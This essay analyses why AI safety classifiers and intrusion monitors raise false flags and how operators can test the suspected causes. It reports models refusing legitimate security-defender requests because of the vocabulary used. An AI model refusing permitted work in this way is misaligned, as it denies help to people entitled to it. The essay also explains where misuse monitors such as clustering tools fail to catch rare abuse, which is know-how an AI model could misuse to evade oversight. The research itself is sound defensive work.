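In one of Julisch's examples of intent-guessing, a misconfigured backup name server (a machine that translates internet names into addresses) copied the full list of names from the main server every half hour. Attackers copy such lists to learn what machines a company has, so the monitor raised an alarm each time, or 1,440 a month. The regular timing is a strong hint that a machine is responsible.

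Some rules enforce a policy that the site may not have. For example, some monitors reported the use of Napster, a file-sharing program, because companies generally banned it. At a company that allowed Napster, all of those alarms would have been false.

Other false flags come from harmless network traffic that resembles an attack. When a machine sends a batch of queries to a name server, the replies arrive at many different ports, so the server appears to be probing the machine for weaknesses. File-transfer programs that connect through an intermediary have to give the intermediary's address instead of their own, and attackers also give another machine's address in an FTP bounce attack.

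People introduce many of these causes on purpose, because they need a new service, a different network layout or a tool for managing the network. Julisch expected such causes to produce many alarms, since people use what they install. The causes are also hard to remove, because people won't switch off a useful service to quiet a monitor, so they usually have to change the rule instead.

Julisch's examples leave distinctive patterns in the log:

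| Root cause | Alarm | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup name server with a wrong setting | Copying of the name list | That server | Main name server |
| Audio server with unusual traffic | Hijacked connection | That server | Its listeners |
| Device that spreads visitors across web servers | Scan of many machines | That device | The company's web servers |
| File-transfer programs on Macs | Request for server information | Many users | One file server |
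| Attacker guessing passwords | Password guessing | One machine | One login server |
| Machines infected with the Code Red worm | Code Red | Outside networks | Internal network |

The password guesser and the worm are real attacks, but they produce patterns as simple and repetitive as the harmless causes do. A tidy cluster of flags is therefore evidence that the flags share a single cause, but it isn't evidence that the cause is benign.

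### Many alarms for one event

The third reason is that monitors often report one event many times. One run of a scanning tool can trigger hundreds of alarms, one for each probe. A network that can only carry small packets splits larger ones, and most monitors raise a separate alarm for each affected packet.

Repeated flags for the same event distort measurements of precision, though they don't make anything harmless look harmful. Suppose ten real scans trigger 300 alarms each, and 500 harmless events trigger one alarm each. Precision is 86% if you count alarms (3,000 of 3,500) but only 2% if you count events (10 of 510). Repetition can just as easily make precision look too low. A classifier that scores every message in a conversation might flag one long horror story 40 times, and an operator who counts flags would think the problem is far bigger than it is. The sign of repetition is a burst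 of near-identical flags from one account within a short time.

### Harm-related words in harmless text

Like the "/exec/" rule, text classifiers can raise false flags by reacting to words that often accompany harm. The clearest count comes from Hu and colleagues, who looked for patterns in GPT-5's errors when it graded language models' responses for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. GPT-5 produced 233 false positives.

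In 143 of these cases (61%), the main pattern was safe text that mentioned something close to harm. This included crisis-support messages, refusals, and romantic or mildly violent language. In another 89 cases (38%), the response discussed a harmful subject for an educational, medical, historical, fictional or similar purpose. One case fitted no pattern.

These two patterns need different treatment. Educational framing also accounted for 63 of the grader's 76 misses, where it classified harmful text as harmless. Telling the grader to be lenient with anything educational would remove some false positives but probably add misses. None of the misses involved the first pattern, but only because Hu and colleagues defined it as *safe* text with harm-related words.

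The violence category accounted for 118 of the 233 false positives. The grader flagged violence in almost 10% of the responses that human annotators considered free of it, compared with about 2% for sexual content. This is likely because violent words have many innocent uses in history, games and computing, though the study doesn't test this explanation.

GPT-5 was right 82% of the time when it called a prompt harmful and 23% of the time when it called a response harmful. Most of that gap comes from the base rate rather than the wording of responses, because harmful prompts were six times as common in the data as harmful responses.

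Since the prompts did not come from live traffic, the 61% may not hold there.

### Defenders who sound like attackers

Security requests are hard to classify because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports a study by Scale, a company that evaluates AI models. The study covers 2,390 real requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, so every refusal denied help to someone with a legitimate purpose.

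Models refused 12.2% of the requests outright, or about 290. They were 2.72 times as likely to refuse when a request contained terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "bypass". The rate varied a lot by task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off weaknesses) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

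Campbell concludes that vocabulary matters more than intent. The figure for log analysis supports him, because that work involves few attack-like terms. The figure for system hardening is harder to explain, because requests about closing off weaknesses presumably contain fewer such terms than requests about malware, but models refused them more often. Tasks also differ in how dangerous the answer could be, so part of the 2.72 may reflect the task rather than the words.

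The study also found that many students explained that they were on the defending team or that the competition was authorised, and that this seemed to make refusals more likely. When the researchers removed the wording about authorisation from refused requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell suggests that a model treats a claim of authorisation as a sign that the task is dangerous. However, the 21.8% is odd, because one would expect a rate near 100% for requests that a model had already refused. Perhaps models often answer on a second attempt, in which case some of the difference could be chance.

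The study measures refusals by the models themselves, not flags from a separate classifier. A model learns to refuse during training and can weigh the whole request, whereas a classifier may be a much smaller program with its own training examples and threshold. The study's numbers therefore don't apply to classifiers, but the mechanism probably does, and it would fit the complaints from April 2026 that a classifier in Claude Code was flagging security teaching materials.

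An operator who suspects this cause should look for flags concentrated in one profession or course but spread over many accounts, with the same few technical terms in the triggering passages. The flagged users' explanations do little to separate true flags from false ones, because an attacker can also claim to be authorised. Campbell proposes sending authorisation to the model as a signal from the surrounding system rather than as text in the request, which is the idea behind verified-access programmes.

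### Identity terms and dialect

A classifier can also learn to treat mentions of a group as a sign of harm because harmful text often mentions that group. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon et al., 2018) examined a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, because people often used it as an insult. The classifier learned this association and gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements in which people described themselves. Adding harmless text with the same identity terms to the training data reduced the problem.

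Biased training labels can cause false flags. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators had made the same mistake, and they were less likely to call such a tweet offensive when the researchers pointed out its dialect.

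An ordinary audit can miss this second cause because reviewers who misjudge a dialect will confirm the classifier's errors. An operator has to compare flag rates between dialects and have people who know the dialect review the flags to find it.

Both studies predate current language models, but newer models still have the problem. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs based on dialect alone. The experiment did not involve misuse flags, but it gives operators a reason to check a language model grader for dialect bias before trusting it to audit a classifier.

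### Facts that the classifier cannot see

Some text is harmless only because of a fact outside it. A resume contains a name, address, telephone number and list of employers, and so does a stalker's file on someone. The two differ in whose details they contain and what the user wants to do with them. This overlap is a plausible explanation for the resume cluster that Clio found, although nobody has published a test of it. This cause would show up as flags in a privacy category on text laid out like a form or a letter.

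In other cases the missing fact is in the same conversation or document, but outside the part that the classifier examined. The best documentation of this problem comes from tools that search computer code for security flaws, whose warnings are effectively flags. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of these tools, some traditional and some based on language models, and classified the causes of 5,896 false positives. In 861 of them (15%), the tool had not followed the code far enough.

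In one example, Claude Code reported that a function could stop early without releasing memory it had reserved. The function did stop early, and anyone who read only that function would have agreed with the warning, but the code that called it then released the memory.

The same happens in a chat when a classifier scores only one message, or the last few thousand words, and its input leaves out the opening lines where the user explained they were writing a crime novel. Reviewers can recognise this cause by judging each flag twice, first from the passage the classifier scored and then from the whole conversation. If many verdicts change from harmful to harmless, the classifier needs more context. If reviewers judge the passage harmless from the start, more context probably isn't the main fix.

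### Repeated templates

One harmless passage can produce thousands of flags if software keeps repeating it. In an extreme case, Li and colleagues found that CodeQL, a traditional code-analysis tool, issued 6,345 warnings about the open-source project GPAC, and 4,827 of them came from a single habit of the project's programmers. Certain GPAC functions always return a usable value when programmers follow the project's conventions, so the programmers don't check the result. CodeQL did not account for this and warned wherever the check was missing.

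The search engine that put an encoded dot in all its links was also using a template. In an AI service, the most likely template is a system prompt, which a developer writes once and the application sends with every conversation. If the prompt contains a list of forbidden subjects, for instance, a classifier that reads it could flag thousands of conversations about other subjects because of the list.

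Templates are among the easiest causes to recognise. The triggering passage is identical or nearly identical across many accounts, the number of flags rises and falls with use of the application, and the first flags appear on the day of a software release. However, a criminal group running many accounts from one script would produce much the same pattern, so the operator has to read the template before dismissing the flags.

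### Policies that do not settle the case

Sometimes a false flag comes from the rule itself, even though the classifier applies it correctly. Hu and colleagues describe an exchange in which the prompt was a single sentence saying that the thumbscrew was an early modern instrument of torture. The model replied with a short history that explained how the device crushed fingers. Annotators rated the prompt as safe and the response as medium-severity violence, because their scale depends on how much detail a text gives about causing injury.

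By that standard a flag on the reply is correct, though a history teacher would call it a false positive. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. In their tests on public prompts, some responses that their rubric graded as violent were faithful historical or educational answers. Somebody has to decide whether the policy is meant to prevent harmful consequences or unpleasant detail.

A vague policy shows up as lasting disagreement between reviewers. A rule that is clear but too broad is harder to spot, because reviewers will apply it consistently and report high precision. Complaints from users may be the first sign.

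### Counting causes with a codebook

Operators can use a catalogue of causes to decide what to look for, but it doesn't show which causes matter most on a particular service. To find that out, reviewers can take a sample of false positives and assign each one a cause from a codebook, a fixed list of causes with written definitions.

Hu and colleagues used a codebook of seven patterns and allowed one primary pattern per error. Two language models separately coded all 329 errors, including misses and severity errors. Both had access to the prompt, the response, the human labels and the grader's reasoning. They agreed on 267 errors (81.2%). Cohen's kappa was 0.686, which implies about 40% agreement by chance. A third language model decided the other 62 errors.

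That agreement is respectable, but there are enough disputed errors to change the ranking of causes. Harm-related words accounted for 54 more false positives than educational framing. If the third model had assigned 28 of the disputed cases to educational framing instead of harm-related words, educational framing would have been the more common of the two. All three coders were language models, and they may share biases that agreement between them can't reveal. Hu and colleagues call the codes descriptive and do not claim that they establish causes.

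Li and colleagues relied more on people. Two of them read 355 reports, built a codebook from what they found, and settled their disagreements. The team then had Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, use the codebook to label the 5,896 false positives. Codex could propose new causes, but the researchers concluded that none were needed. They checked 425 of its labels by hand and found 87.76% correct. Most mistakes involved warnings with several contributing causes, where Codex had picked the wrong one as primary.

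The coders checked for possible causes in a fixed order and recorded the first that applied as the primary cause. They first asked whether the tool had identified a harmless point in the code as one that could involve a flaw. In one example, a language model treated a variable named "new" as newly reserved memory, presumably because "new" is also the C++ command for reserving memory. If the tool had picked a relevant point, the coders asked whether it had traced the code correctly and far enough, then whether it had interpreted the code's behavior correctly, and lastly whether it had followed its instructions.

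Li and colleagues justify the order by arguing that later reasoning can't correct a warning that starts from the wrong place. The order also makes the counts hard to compare. Mistaken points account for 3,734 of the false positives, or 63%, but this includes every warning that had both a mistaken point and some other fault. The 861 cases of missing context include only warnings in which the tool had started from the right place. An operator who wants to know how many flags a repair might affect should record secondary causes too.

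The mix of tools also affects the totals. IRIS, which combines a language model with CodeQL, produced 1,640 of the 3,734 mistaken points when it ran on GPT-4. Without those runs, the share of mistaken points falls from 63% to 52%. For CodeQL alone, the largest cause was missing context, at 36%, compared with only 16% for mistaken points. A company with several classifiers should therefore count causes separately for each one.

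Sampling can hide how common a cause is. Li and colleagues examined at most 300 warnings per tool and project, which kept GPAC from dominating the results. But this cap also means that the GPAC convention, which produced 4,827 warnings, can account for no more than 300 of the 5,896 coded cases. An operator who samples this way needs to weight each group by its actual number of flags before ranking the causes.

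Even a well-weighted count doesn't identify a root cause that somebody can fix. The label "Harm-related words in safe text" describes a grader's error in 143 cases, but it doesn't identify a word to handle differently. None of the eight causes in Li and colleagues' codebook would have identified GPAC's convention either. An operator can use the codebook to decide what kind of repair to consider, such as more context or a clearer policy, and use clusters of similar flags to find the particular phrase, template or account. To combine the two, the operator can code a few dozen flags from each large cluster. If nearly all of them receive the same code, the operator has a specific possible cause to test.

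## Testing whether a suspected cause is the real one

A cluster in which nearly every flag has the same code can still have more than one cause. Suppose 2,000 of the detective game's 3,000 false flags come from murders the model narrates, and the other 1,000 come from a crisis-line notice required by the system prompt. The flags share a rule, an application and a source, so they form one cluster, but removing the notice would stop only a third of them. If the company's other games use the same notice, it will also cause false flags in other clusters.

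The easiest tests of a suspected cause require only the log. Others require access to the classifier, stored traffic or a colleague's time, so it makes sense to run them only if the easier tests haven't ruled out the cause.

### Checking that the cluster is stable

Clustering programs find clusters even in random data, and people are good at inventing explanations for them. Julisch therefore built a replication test into his program. The program clustered the log twice, each time using the same random 60% plus a different half of the remainder, and kept only the generalised alarms that appeared both times.

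This test is lenient because the two samples share three quarters of their alarms. A cluster of 1,000 alarms would have about 800 in each sample, give or take 25, so the cluster would rarely fail unless it was close to the minimum size. Julisch found that failures were very rare, and he chose the 60% after informal trials. The test can catch chance effects of sampling, but it doesn't catch clusters that mix two causes.

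An operator could make the test stricter by splitting the flags by account instead of at random. If one customer's script produced a whole cluster, two random samples would both contain it, but a split by account would put it in only one. The analyst would then have reason to look at that customer first, though the cluster could still be meaningful.

Julisch also gave analysts two ways to examine a cluster. If a generalised alarm covered 5,000 alarms from "web server", a histogram showed how many came from each server. An analyst should investigate a cluster with 4,900 alarms from one machine differently from one spread evenly over fifty. The analyst could also undo the program's merges one at a time, down to single alarms if necessary. For flagged conversations, histograms would show how many came from each account, system prompt and classifier version.

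He considered the standard indices of cluster quality and used none of them. Some compare the program's clusters with the correct ones. The Rand index, for example, looks at every pair of items and asks whether both groupings treat it alike, by putting the two items together or by keeping them apart:

Rand index = pairs treated alike / all pairs

If the program groups four flags as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the correct grouping is {1, 2, 3} and {4}, the groupings agree on three of the six pairs and the index is 0.5. The index requires a correct grouping to compare against, which is hard to obtain. Sorting alarms by hand is slow and error-prone, and an experiment with planted causes is only useful if the laboratory network resembles a real one.

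Other indices measure how well the clusters fit the data, for instance how compact and separate they are. The results depend heavily on the choice of index and on what counts as random data, and Julisch found few guidelines for either choice. He also warned that a grouping that merged six real clusters into four would probably still pass. Even clusters that fit the data well may be irrelevant to the question. In his example, a plot of wine consumption against price for lawyers, engineers and students has two neat clusters, neither of which matches a profession.

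### Comparing flags with unflagged look-alikes

A real trigger should be more common in flagged items than in unflagged ones, but the two groups need to be similar in other ways. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using the example of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, comparing the average scores of negative and positive reviews measures the effect of typos too. Sentiment could then appear to have a large effect on the scores even if it has none.

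To reduce confounding, the analyst can match each flagged conversation with an unflagged one that has the same application, language and topic and about the same length, then check both for the suspected trigger. Suppose there are 200 pairs of game conversations. In 90 pairs only the flagged conversation contains "kill", and in 15 only the unflagged one does. The other 95 pairs don't affect the estimate, because the word is in both conversations or in neither. The odds ratio is 90/15 = 6, and the difference of 75 pairs is about seven standard deviations (75/√105) from the even split expected if the word were unrelated to flagging.

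Even so, matching removes only the differences the analyst thought of, so it can't separate "kill" from combat statistics that often appear alongside it.

A flag rate that rises with the number of suspected triggers is better evidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports such a test of guard models, which are classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. The test set, NotInject, has harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). One guard, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. The percentages imply 113 prompts in each group, so Granite flagged 2 and 12 prompts. Another guard, Qwen3Guard, went from no flags to four, which could be chance. The groups also contain different prompts, so those with three trigger words may differ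 in other ways.

### Editing one feature at a time

The analyst can avoid most of these doubts by changing only the suspected trigger in a harmless flagged text and scoring it again with the same classifier version. The illustrative scores below are averages over 100 harmless game conversations, with a threshold of 0.70.

| Version of the text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 |
| Reworded, keeping "kill" and the combat statistics | 0.81 |
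| "Kill" replaced with "defeat" | 0.78 |
| Statistics rewritten as ordinary sentences | 0.31 |
| Both changes | 0.27 |

"Kill" seemed a likely cause in the matched comparison, but replacing it hardly lowers the score. Rewriting the statistics brings the average score far below the threshold, so the classifier is probably reacting to their layout. The reworded version is a control, because if its score had also dropped to 0.3, the analyst would have learned only that rewriting lowers scores.

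Rewriting often changes more than the analyst intended. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, even when told to change nothing else. In one experiment, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to begin with a consonant. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score, but one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos.

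Their remedy is to rewrite twice. When GPT-4o changed the same review back so that it began with a vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is the right answer. For a suspected trigger of false flags, the calculation would be:

effect = average of (score with the trigger removed and then restored − score with the trigger removed)

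As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites moved further from zero, while those from double rewrites stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60. The method assumes the editor makes the same kinds of unintended changes in both directions, and that these changes affect the score independently of the trigger. The second assumption is doubtful for a classifier whose scores can't go above 1, since a change that matters at 0.5 may have no visible effect at 0.98.

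Researchers also need to filter out bad rewrites. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editing model has to preserve even awkward phrasing and may mark an edit as impossible. A second model judges each rewrite. If a rewrite fails, another model tries once to correct it, and the researchers discard it if it still fails. *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on reward models, uses simpler rules, such as rejecting a rewrite that shares too few words with the original.

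Discarding bad rewrites can bias the result towards texts that are easy to edit. If the suspected cause is the menacing tone of a whole story, for example, most rewrites will fail. The *DynaCF* method treats a text with no valid rewrite as if the suspected feature had no effect on it. That may be a reasonable default in training, but an analyst should record the text as untestable.

Oesterling and colleagues fitted readable rules to language model graders, then tested the rules by having GPT-4o edit texts that a grader had called unsafe. The edits were meant to make the rules call each text safe. If the grader still called the text unsafe, the rules had probably picked up a feature that didn't matter to it. The rules and the graders agreed on most of the edited texts, which the researchers took as evidence that the rules had captured real causes. However, an edit can also change whether the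 text is harmful.

That conclusion seems too strong to me for such tests in general, because many edits replaced dangerous items with harmless ones or made instructions vaguer.

A competent grader should change its verdict when an edit makes a text safer, whatever rules someone has fitted to the grader. Other edits only add a disclaimer and leave the content unchanged. When testing false flags, a reviewer who can't see the scores should confirm that each text is harmless both before and after the edit.

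The analyst can also keep the words and change the intent. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) paired 150 harmful prompts with 150 harmless ones that used the same sensitive vocabulary. A small reasoning model refused 148 of the harmful prompts and 142 of the harmless ones. This suggests that the model was reacting to the vocabulary, but a model that refused nearly everything would produce the same figures. Testing it on harmless prompts without the vocabulary would distinguish the two explanations.

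Some flags occur only when two features appear together. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes a model, trained to resist prompt injection, that followed instructions to "override timeout settings" but refused guidance to "bypass certificate validation in development environments". The paper attributes the refusal to the combination of a trigger word with security terms. The two examples don't prove this, because they also use different trigger words. An analyst would have to score all four combinations, with and without the trigger word and with and without the security terms, as in the table above for "kill" and the statistics. If a flag needs both features, removing either one stops it, so an analyst who tested only removals could attribute the whole effect to each.

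An operator that trains its own classifier can also edit the training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested this on a language model's refusals, using 256 harmful queries and five keywords, including "kill" and "steal". In each of five training runs, the researchers added an explicit refusal statement only to the roughly 51 responses whose queries contained one chosen keyword. The resulting model became less willing to answer harmless queries with that keyword, while its answers to harmless queries with the other keywords stayed largely the same. Retraining takes far more resources than editing a few hundred texts, but it can show where a trigger came from.

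### Using attribution to choose what to edit

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a text contributed to its score, which can save an analyst from guessing which words to edit. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that one guard's attention was concentrated on the word "ignore". The researchers then tried a harmless sentence containing "ignore", and both that guard and a second one flagged it. Scoring the same sentence without "ignore" would have completed the test.

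Different methods can attribute the same classifier's scores to different words. SHAP adds a word to many combinations of the other words and averages the changes in the score. Integrated Gradients gradually turns a blank input into the real text and adds up the score's sensitivity to each word along the way. When *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied both to one harmful-content classifier, SHAP emphasised a few explicit words, while Integrated Gradients distributed the attribution across many more.

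Even correctly calculated SHAP values can be misleading about how edits affect a score. Suppose a classifier gives a text a score of 0.9 if it contains both "bypass" and "certificate", and 0.1 otherwise. For a text with both words, SHAP splits the 0.8 difference equally and credits each word with 0.4. But no edit changes the score by 0.4, since deleting either word from that text lowers the score by the full 0.8, and adding just one of them to a text with neither has no effect.

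*Which Modality Decides?* (2026), a study of classifiers that combine images and text, adds that looking for unusual attributions can miss a shortcut the classifier always uses. Most of its evidence comes from classifiers in which the researchers planted the shortcut. An operator could likewise plant a known trigger in a test copy of its classifier and check whether the attribution method finds it.

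Some guard models also write an explanation of each verdict. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) found that guards for images and text could reach the right verdict while attributing the harm to the wrong target or category. Larger models and extra reasoning did not reliably fix this. An explanation, much like a SHAP score, can therefore suggest edits to test but can't confirm the cause by itself.

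### Using old traffic and dated events

When flags jump after a classifier update, the cause may be the update or a change in traffic. An operator that kept the previous version can check by running both versions on traffic from before and after the jump. These flag rates are again illustrative.

| | Previous classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic before the jump | 0.50% | 0.80% |
| Traffic after the jump | 0.55% | 0.90% |

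The 0.50% and 0.90% figures come from the live service, and the other two come from the replay. Changing the classifier adds 0.30 points on the old traffic and 0.35 on the new, so it accounts for most of the 0.40-point rise. The best place to look for the cause is in the conversations that only the new version flags.

A fair replay requires the old threshold and the same input, including any system prompt and earlier messages that the classifier received. Privacy rules may forbid storing the conversations needed for this. A company that rents its classifier may also lose access to the old version, but it can still regularly score a fixed set of test texts and look for sudden changes in the scores.

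For causes outside the classifier, the analyst can compare sudden increases in flags with a record of software releases, policy changes and new customers. Julisch traced 563,205 "Fragmented IP" alarms to a temporary network problem on 5 and 6 February 2001. The dates and the type of alarm both fitted this explanation. He was less sure why scans and attacks on name servers had increased a hundredfold on most internet-facing monitors between April and September. He conjectured that it was related to a public warning in January about flaws in a widely used name-server program, but with a gap of several months, many other events could fit equally well.

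Timing is stronger evidence of a cause when only some accounts were exposed to the change. If a developer gives half its customers a new system prompt and flags rise only in that half, a general change in users' behaviour is unlikely to explain the rise.

### Asking a second analyst

Julisch's colleagues re-analysed ten logs and got consistent results. The check was quick, at one to two hours per log, but ten consistent results are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. Julisch also doesn't explain how he chose the logs or measured consistency. His colleagues seem to have worked from the same generalised alarms. If so, they could not have noticed when one description covered two causes.

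For a stricter check, the second analyst could get a random sample of the original flags without the first analyst's explanation. Before anyone tests an edit, both analysts could write down which one they expect to stop the flags. If they name different edits, the test will show which analyst, if either, was right.

### When to stop, and what to record

A root cause has to be fixable, so how far back to trace the causes depends on who will make the repair. In one of Julisch's examples, a poor manufacturing procedure leads to a faulty fuel gauge, whose false warnings force an aeroplane to land. An airline could stop at the gauge and replace it, while the manufacturer would have to go back to the procedure. Similarly, a company that rents its classifier may stop once it finds that the rule reacts to combat statistics, but the supplier should look for the training examples that caused this.

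An investigation can also stop too early, because the component that raises the alarms may only be affected by a fault elsewhere. Julisch describes a router with a faulty memory cell that makes one route look much worse than it is. Traffic moves to a second router, which becomes congested and raises alarms, while the faulty router raises none. Adding capacity to the second router might stop the alarms, but the memory cell would still be broken.

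Sometimes the available records aren't enough to establish the cause. For the fragmented messages that he tentatively blamed on modems, Julisch didn't know which modems the customers used or what equipment their internet providers had. For the unknown protocol, the monitor had stored too little about the traffic. He also couldn't find out who ran the outside machine that contacted the firewall at the end of the month.

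In such cases the analyst should record the competing explanations, the tests already done, the missing fact that would decide between them, and who might supply it. Better logging may settle the next case. Julisch suggested collecting records of which machine had which network address at a given time, though he considered this too large a project for his thesis. Until the missing fact is found, the analyst should keep the flags marked as unresolved, because the unknown protocol may well have been an attacker's hidden channel.

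## How uneven and noisy flag counts hide real misuse

Julisch suspected that the unknown protocol was a covert channel, but it triggered only 861 of the 156,380 alarms in his April log, or about 0.6%. Attackers sometimes use obscure protocols as covert channels because many security tools ignore protocols they can't interpret. A closer look at the alarms seemed to support his suspicion, but he couldn't confirm it.

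If he was right, the most serious event in the log produced only the eighth-largest cluster. The company's own search engine triggered 108,323 alarms that month, so a 0.8% increase in clicks on search results would have added as many alarms as the suspected channel did.

By contrast, a temporary network fault in February 2001 produced 563,205 alarms in two days, about 650 times as many as the suspected channel, without any misuse. In April, another temporary fault set off 1,415,167 alarms at a monitor outside a large company's firewall. Real attacks normally caused most of that monitor's alarms, but the filters that Julisch derived from the April log dealt mostly with the fault.

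Julisch recommends watching the number of alarms per unit of time, because a sharp rise is a strong sign of a new root cause. This would have revealed both faults quickly, but probably not the suspected channel, which added less than 1% to the month's total.

### A campaign of 150 flags

Suppose a service averages about 50,000 flags a week. A popular game produces 48,000 of them, all harmless, and its weekly count has a standard deviation of 2,000. The other 2,000 flags include all the real misuse, and their weekly count has a standard deviation of about 45. Then a few accounts start writing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up their passwords, and this campaign adds 150 flags a week.

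If the game's flags and the other flags vary independently, their variances add up:

standard deviation of the total = √(2,000² + 45²) ≈ 2,000

The game therefore accounts for nearly all the variation in the total.

| Flags counted | Weekly average | Standard deviation | Size of the campaign in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 50,000 | 2,000 | 0.075 |
| All except the game's | 2,000 | 45 | 3.3 |

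By chance alone, the total would be at least 150 above its average in about 47% of weeks, while the count without the game would be that far above its average in only about 1 week in 2,000.

The weekly number of flags from the game typically varies by as much as the number of flags from all other causes combined. If all those other flags stopped, the weekly total would fall by one standard deviation, and it falls at least that far below average by chance in about one week in six.

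An operator might investigate whenever a count rises three standard deviations above its average. If the count excluded the game, the campaign would have about a 63% chance of triggering an investigation each week. The chance would be 0.17% using the total count, which includes the game, compared with 0.13% in a week without the campaign. Averaging over more weeks would help very little, because random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of weeks. The campaign would have to continue for 1,600 weeks, or about 30 years, to raise the average total by three standard deviations.

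### When flags are not independent

The figure of 45 is the square root of 2,000. It comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen independently at a constant average rate. If the game's 48,000 flags fit this distribution, they would vary by only about 219, the square root of 48,000. They vary by 2,000 because they all depend on how many people are playing.

The other flags may also rise and fall together, which makes the campaign harder to detect even with the game removed.

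| Condition | Standard deviation without the game | Size of the campaign in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Flags are independent | 45 | 3.3 |
| The operator fails to remove 5% of the game's flags | 110 | 1.4 |
| Each event produces ten flags | 141 | 1.1 |
| Traffic to the whole service varies by 10% | 205 | 0.7 |

In the second row, the game's 5% swing is 100 flags, and √(45² + 100²) is about 110. In the third, 200 independent events produce ten flags each, so the standard deviation is 10 × √200. In the last row, a 10% variation in traffic adds a swing of 200 flags.

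The calculation for the total also assumed that the game's flags vary independently of the others. This assumption matters much less, because even if the two counts were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of the total would be 2,045 instead of 2,000.

The operator should therefore estimate the standard deviation from past weeks instead of taking a square root. The operator should first set aside weeks with known incidents, because one burst like the February fault could inflate the estimate for months.

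Dividing flags by conversations (normalisation) removes swings caused by traffic, but it can also hide misuse. Suppose a new customer adds 10% to the service's traffic and triggers no flags, while the campaign raises the weekly total from 2,000 flags to 2,150. Flags per conversation would fall by about 2%, even though misuse had increased. Calculating the rate separately for each application would avoid this, but the rates for small applications would be noisy.

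### What a single average leaves out

Before relying on a total, an operator can check how many causes it really reflects. One measure is the effective number of causes:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

Ten causes with a tenth of the flags each give an effective number of 10. As one cause approaches 100% of the flags, the effective number approaches 1. Grouping Julisch's April log by alarm type, and treating the unclustered alarms as many tiny causes, gives about 1.5. The total therefore almost entirely reflected how often people visited web addresses with an encoded dot. Without those alarms, the effective number rises to about 5 and the suspected channel's share from 0.6% to 2.8%. The measure does not show whether the dominant cause is harmless, so somebody still has to investigate it.

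Overall precision can hide a small category in the same way. In the earlier example, the weapons rule accounted for less than 2% of the flags but 47% of the harmful items. One in two weapons flags was harmful, compared with one in 54 flags overall. An operator who saw only the overall precision of 1.9% might decide that the flags aren't worth reading.

Overall precision can also fall when no rule has got worse. If a new game added 50,000 harmless flags, precision would halve to 0.9%. An operator who responded by raising every threshold would needlessly lose some of the weapons rule's correct flags.

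### Why clustering misses a single extreme case

Minimum cluster sizes can exclude rare misuse. Julisch's default minimum is a tenth of the alarms, which would have been 15,638 for the whole April log. The suspected channel could still form a separate cluster because the program removed larger clusters first and never merged different types of alarm. Even so, 7,281 alarms fell outside the thirteen largest clusters. That is more than eight times as many as the suspected channel produced, so a channel that set off only 100 alarms could easily have been among them.

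Clio requires each cluster to include a minimum number of accounts, so it would also remove a cluster produced by a single offender, however many conversations it contained. Anthropic drops Clio's minimums for safety work, but Tamkin and colleagues concede that even then Clio isn't useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse", because it only identifies patterns across many conversations.

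This happens partly because k-means places cluster centres to minimise the total squared distance between conversations and their nearest centres. Giving one unusual conversation its own centre removes only that conversation's distance from the total, while using the centre to split a large cluster can reduce the distances of thousands. The unusual conversation therefore tends to end up in the nearest large cluster.

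Suppose that cluster has 1,000 conversations. The model that names it reads 50 random summaries, so it has a 5% chance of reading the extreme one. Even if it does, its task is to describe what the summaries have in common. If the extreme conversation has a concern score of 5 and the other 999 have a score of 1, the cluster's average is 1.004. An analyst would have no reason to open the cluster. A density-based method might leave the extreme conversation unclustered, but it might also leave out half of the other text.

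To find a single extreme case, the operator has to score conversations individually and have someone read those with the highest scores. Because harm is rare, many of these may be false positives. If a grader wrongly gave the highest score to 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations, reviewers would have to read about 1,000 false positives for every 10 million conversations scored.

Clustering is better at finding misuse that looks harmless in any single conversation. Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded they were working together, and removed them. Another group of accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Tamkin and colleagues say several such attempts would have evaded simple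 text matching.

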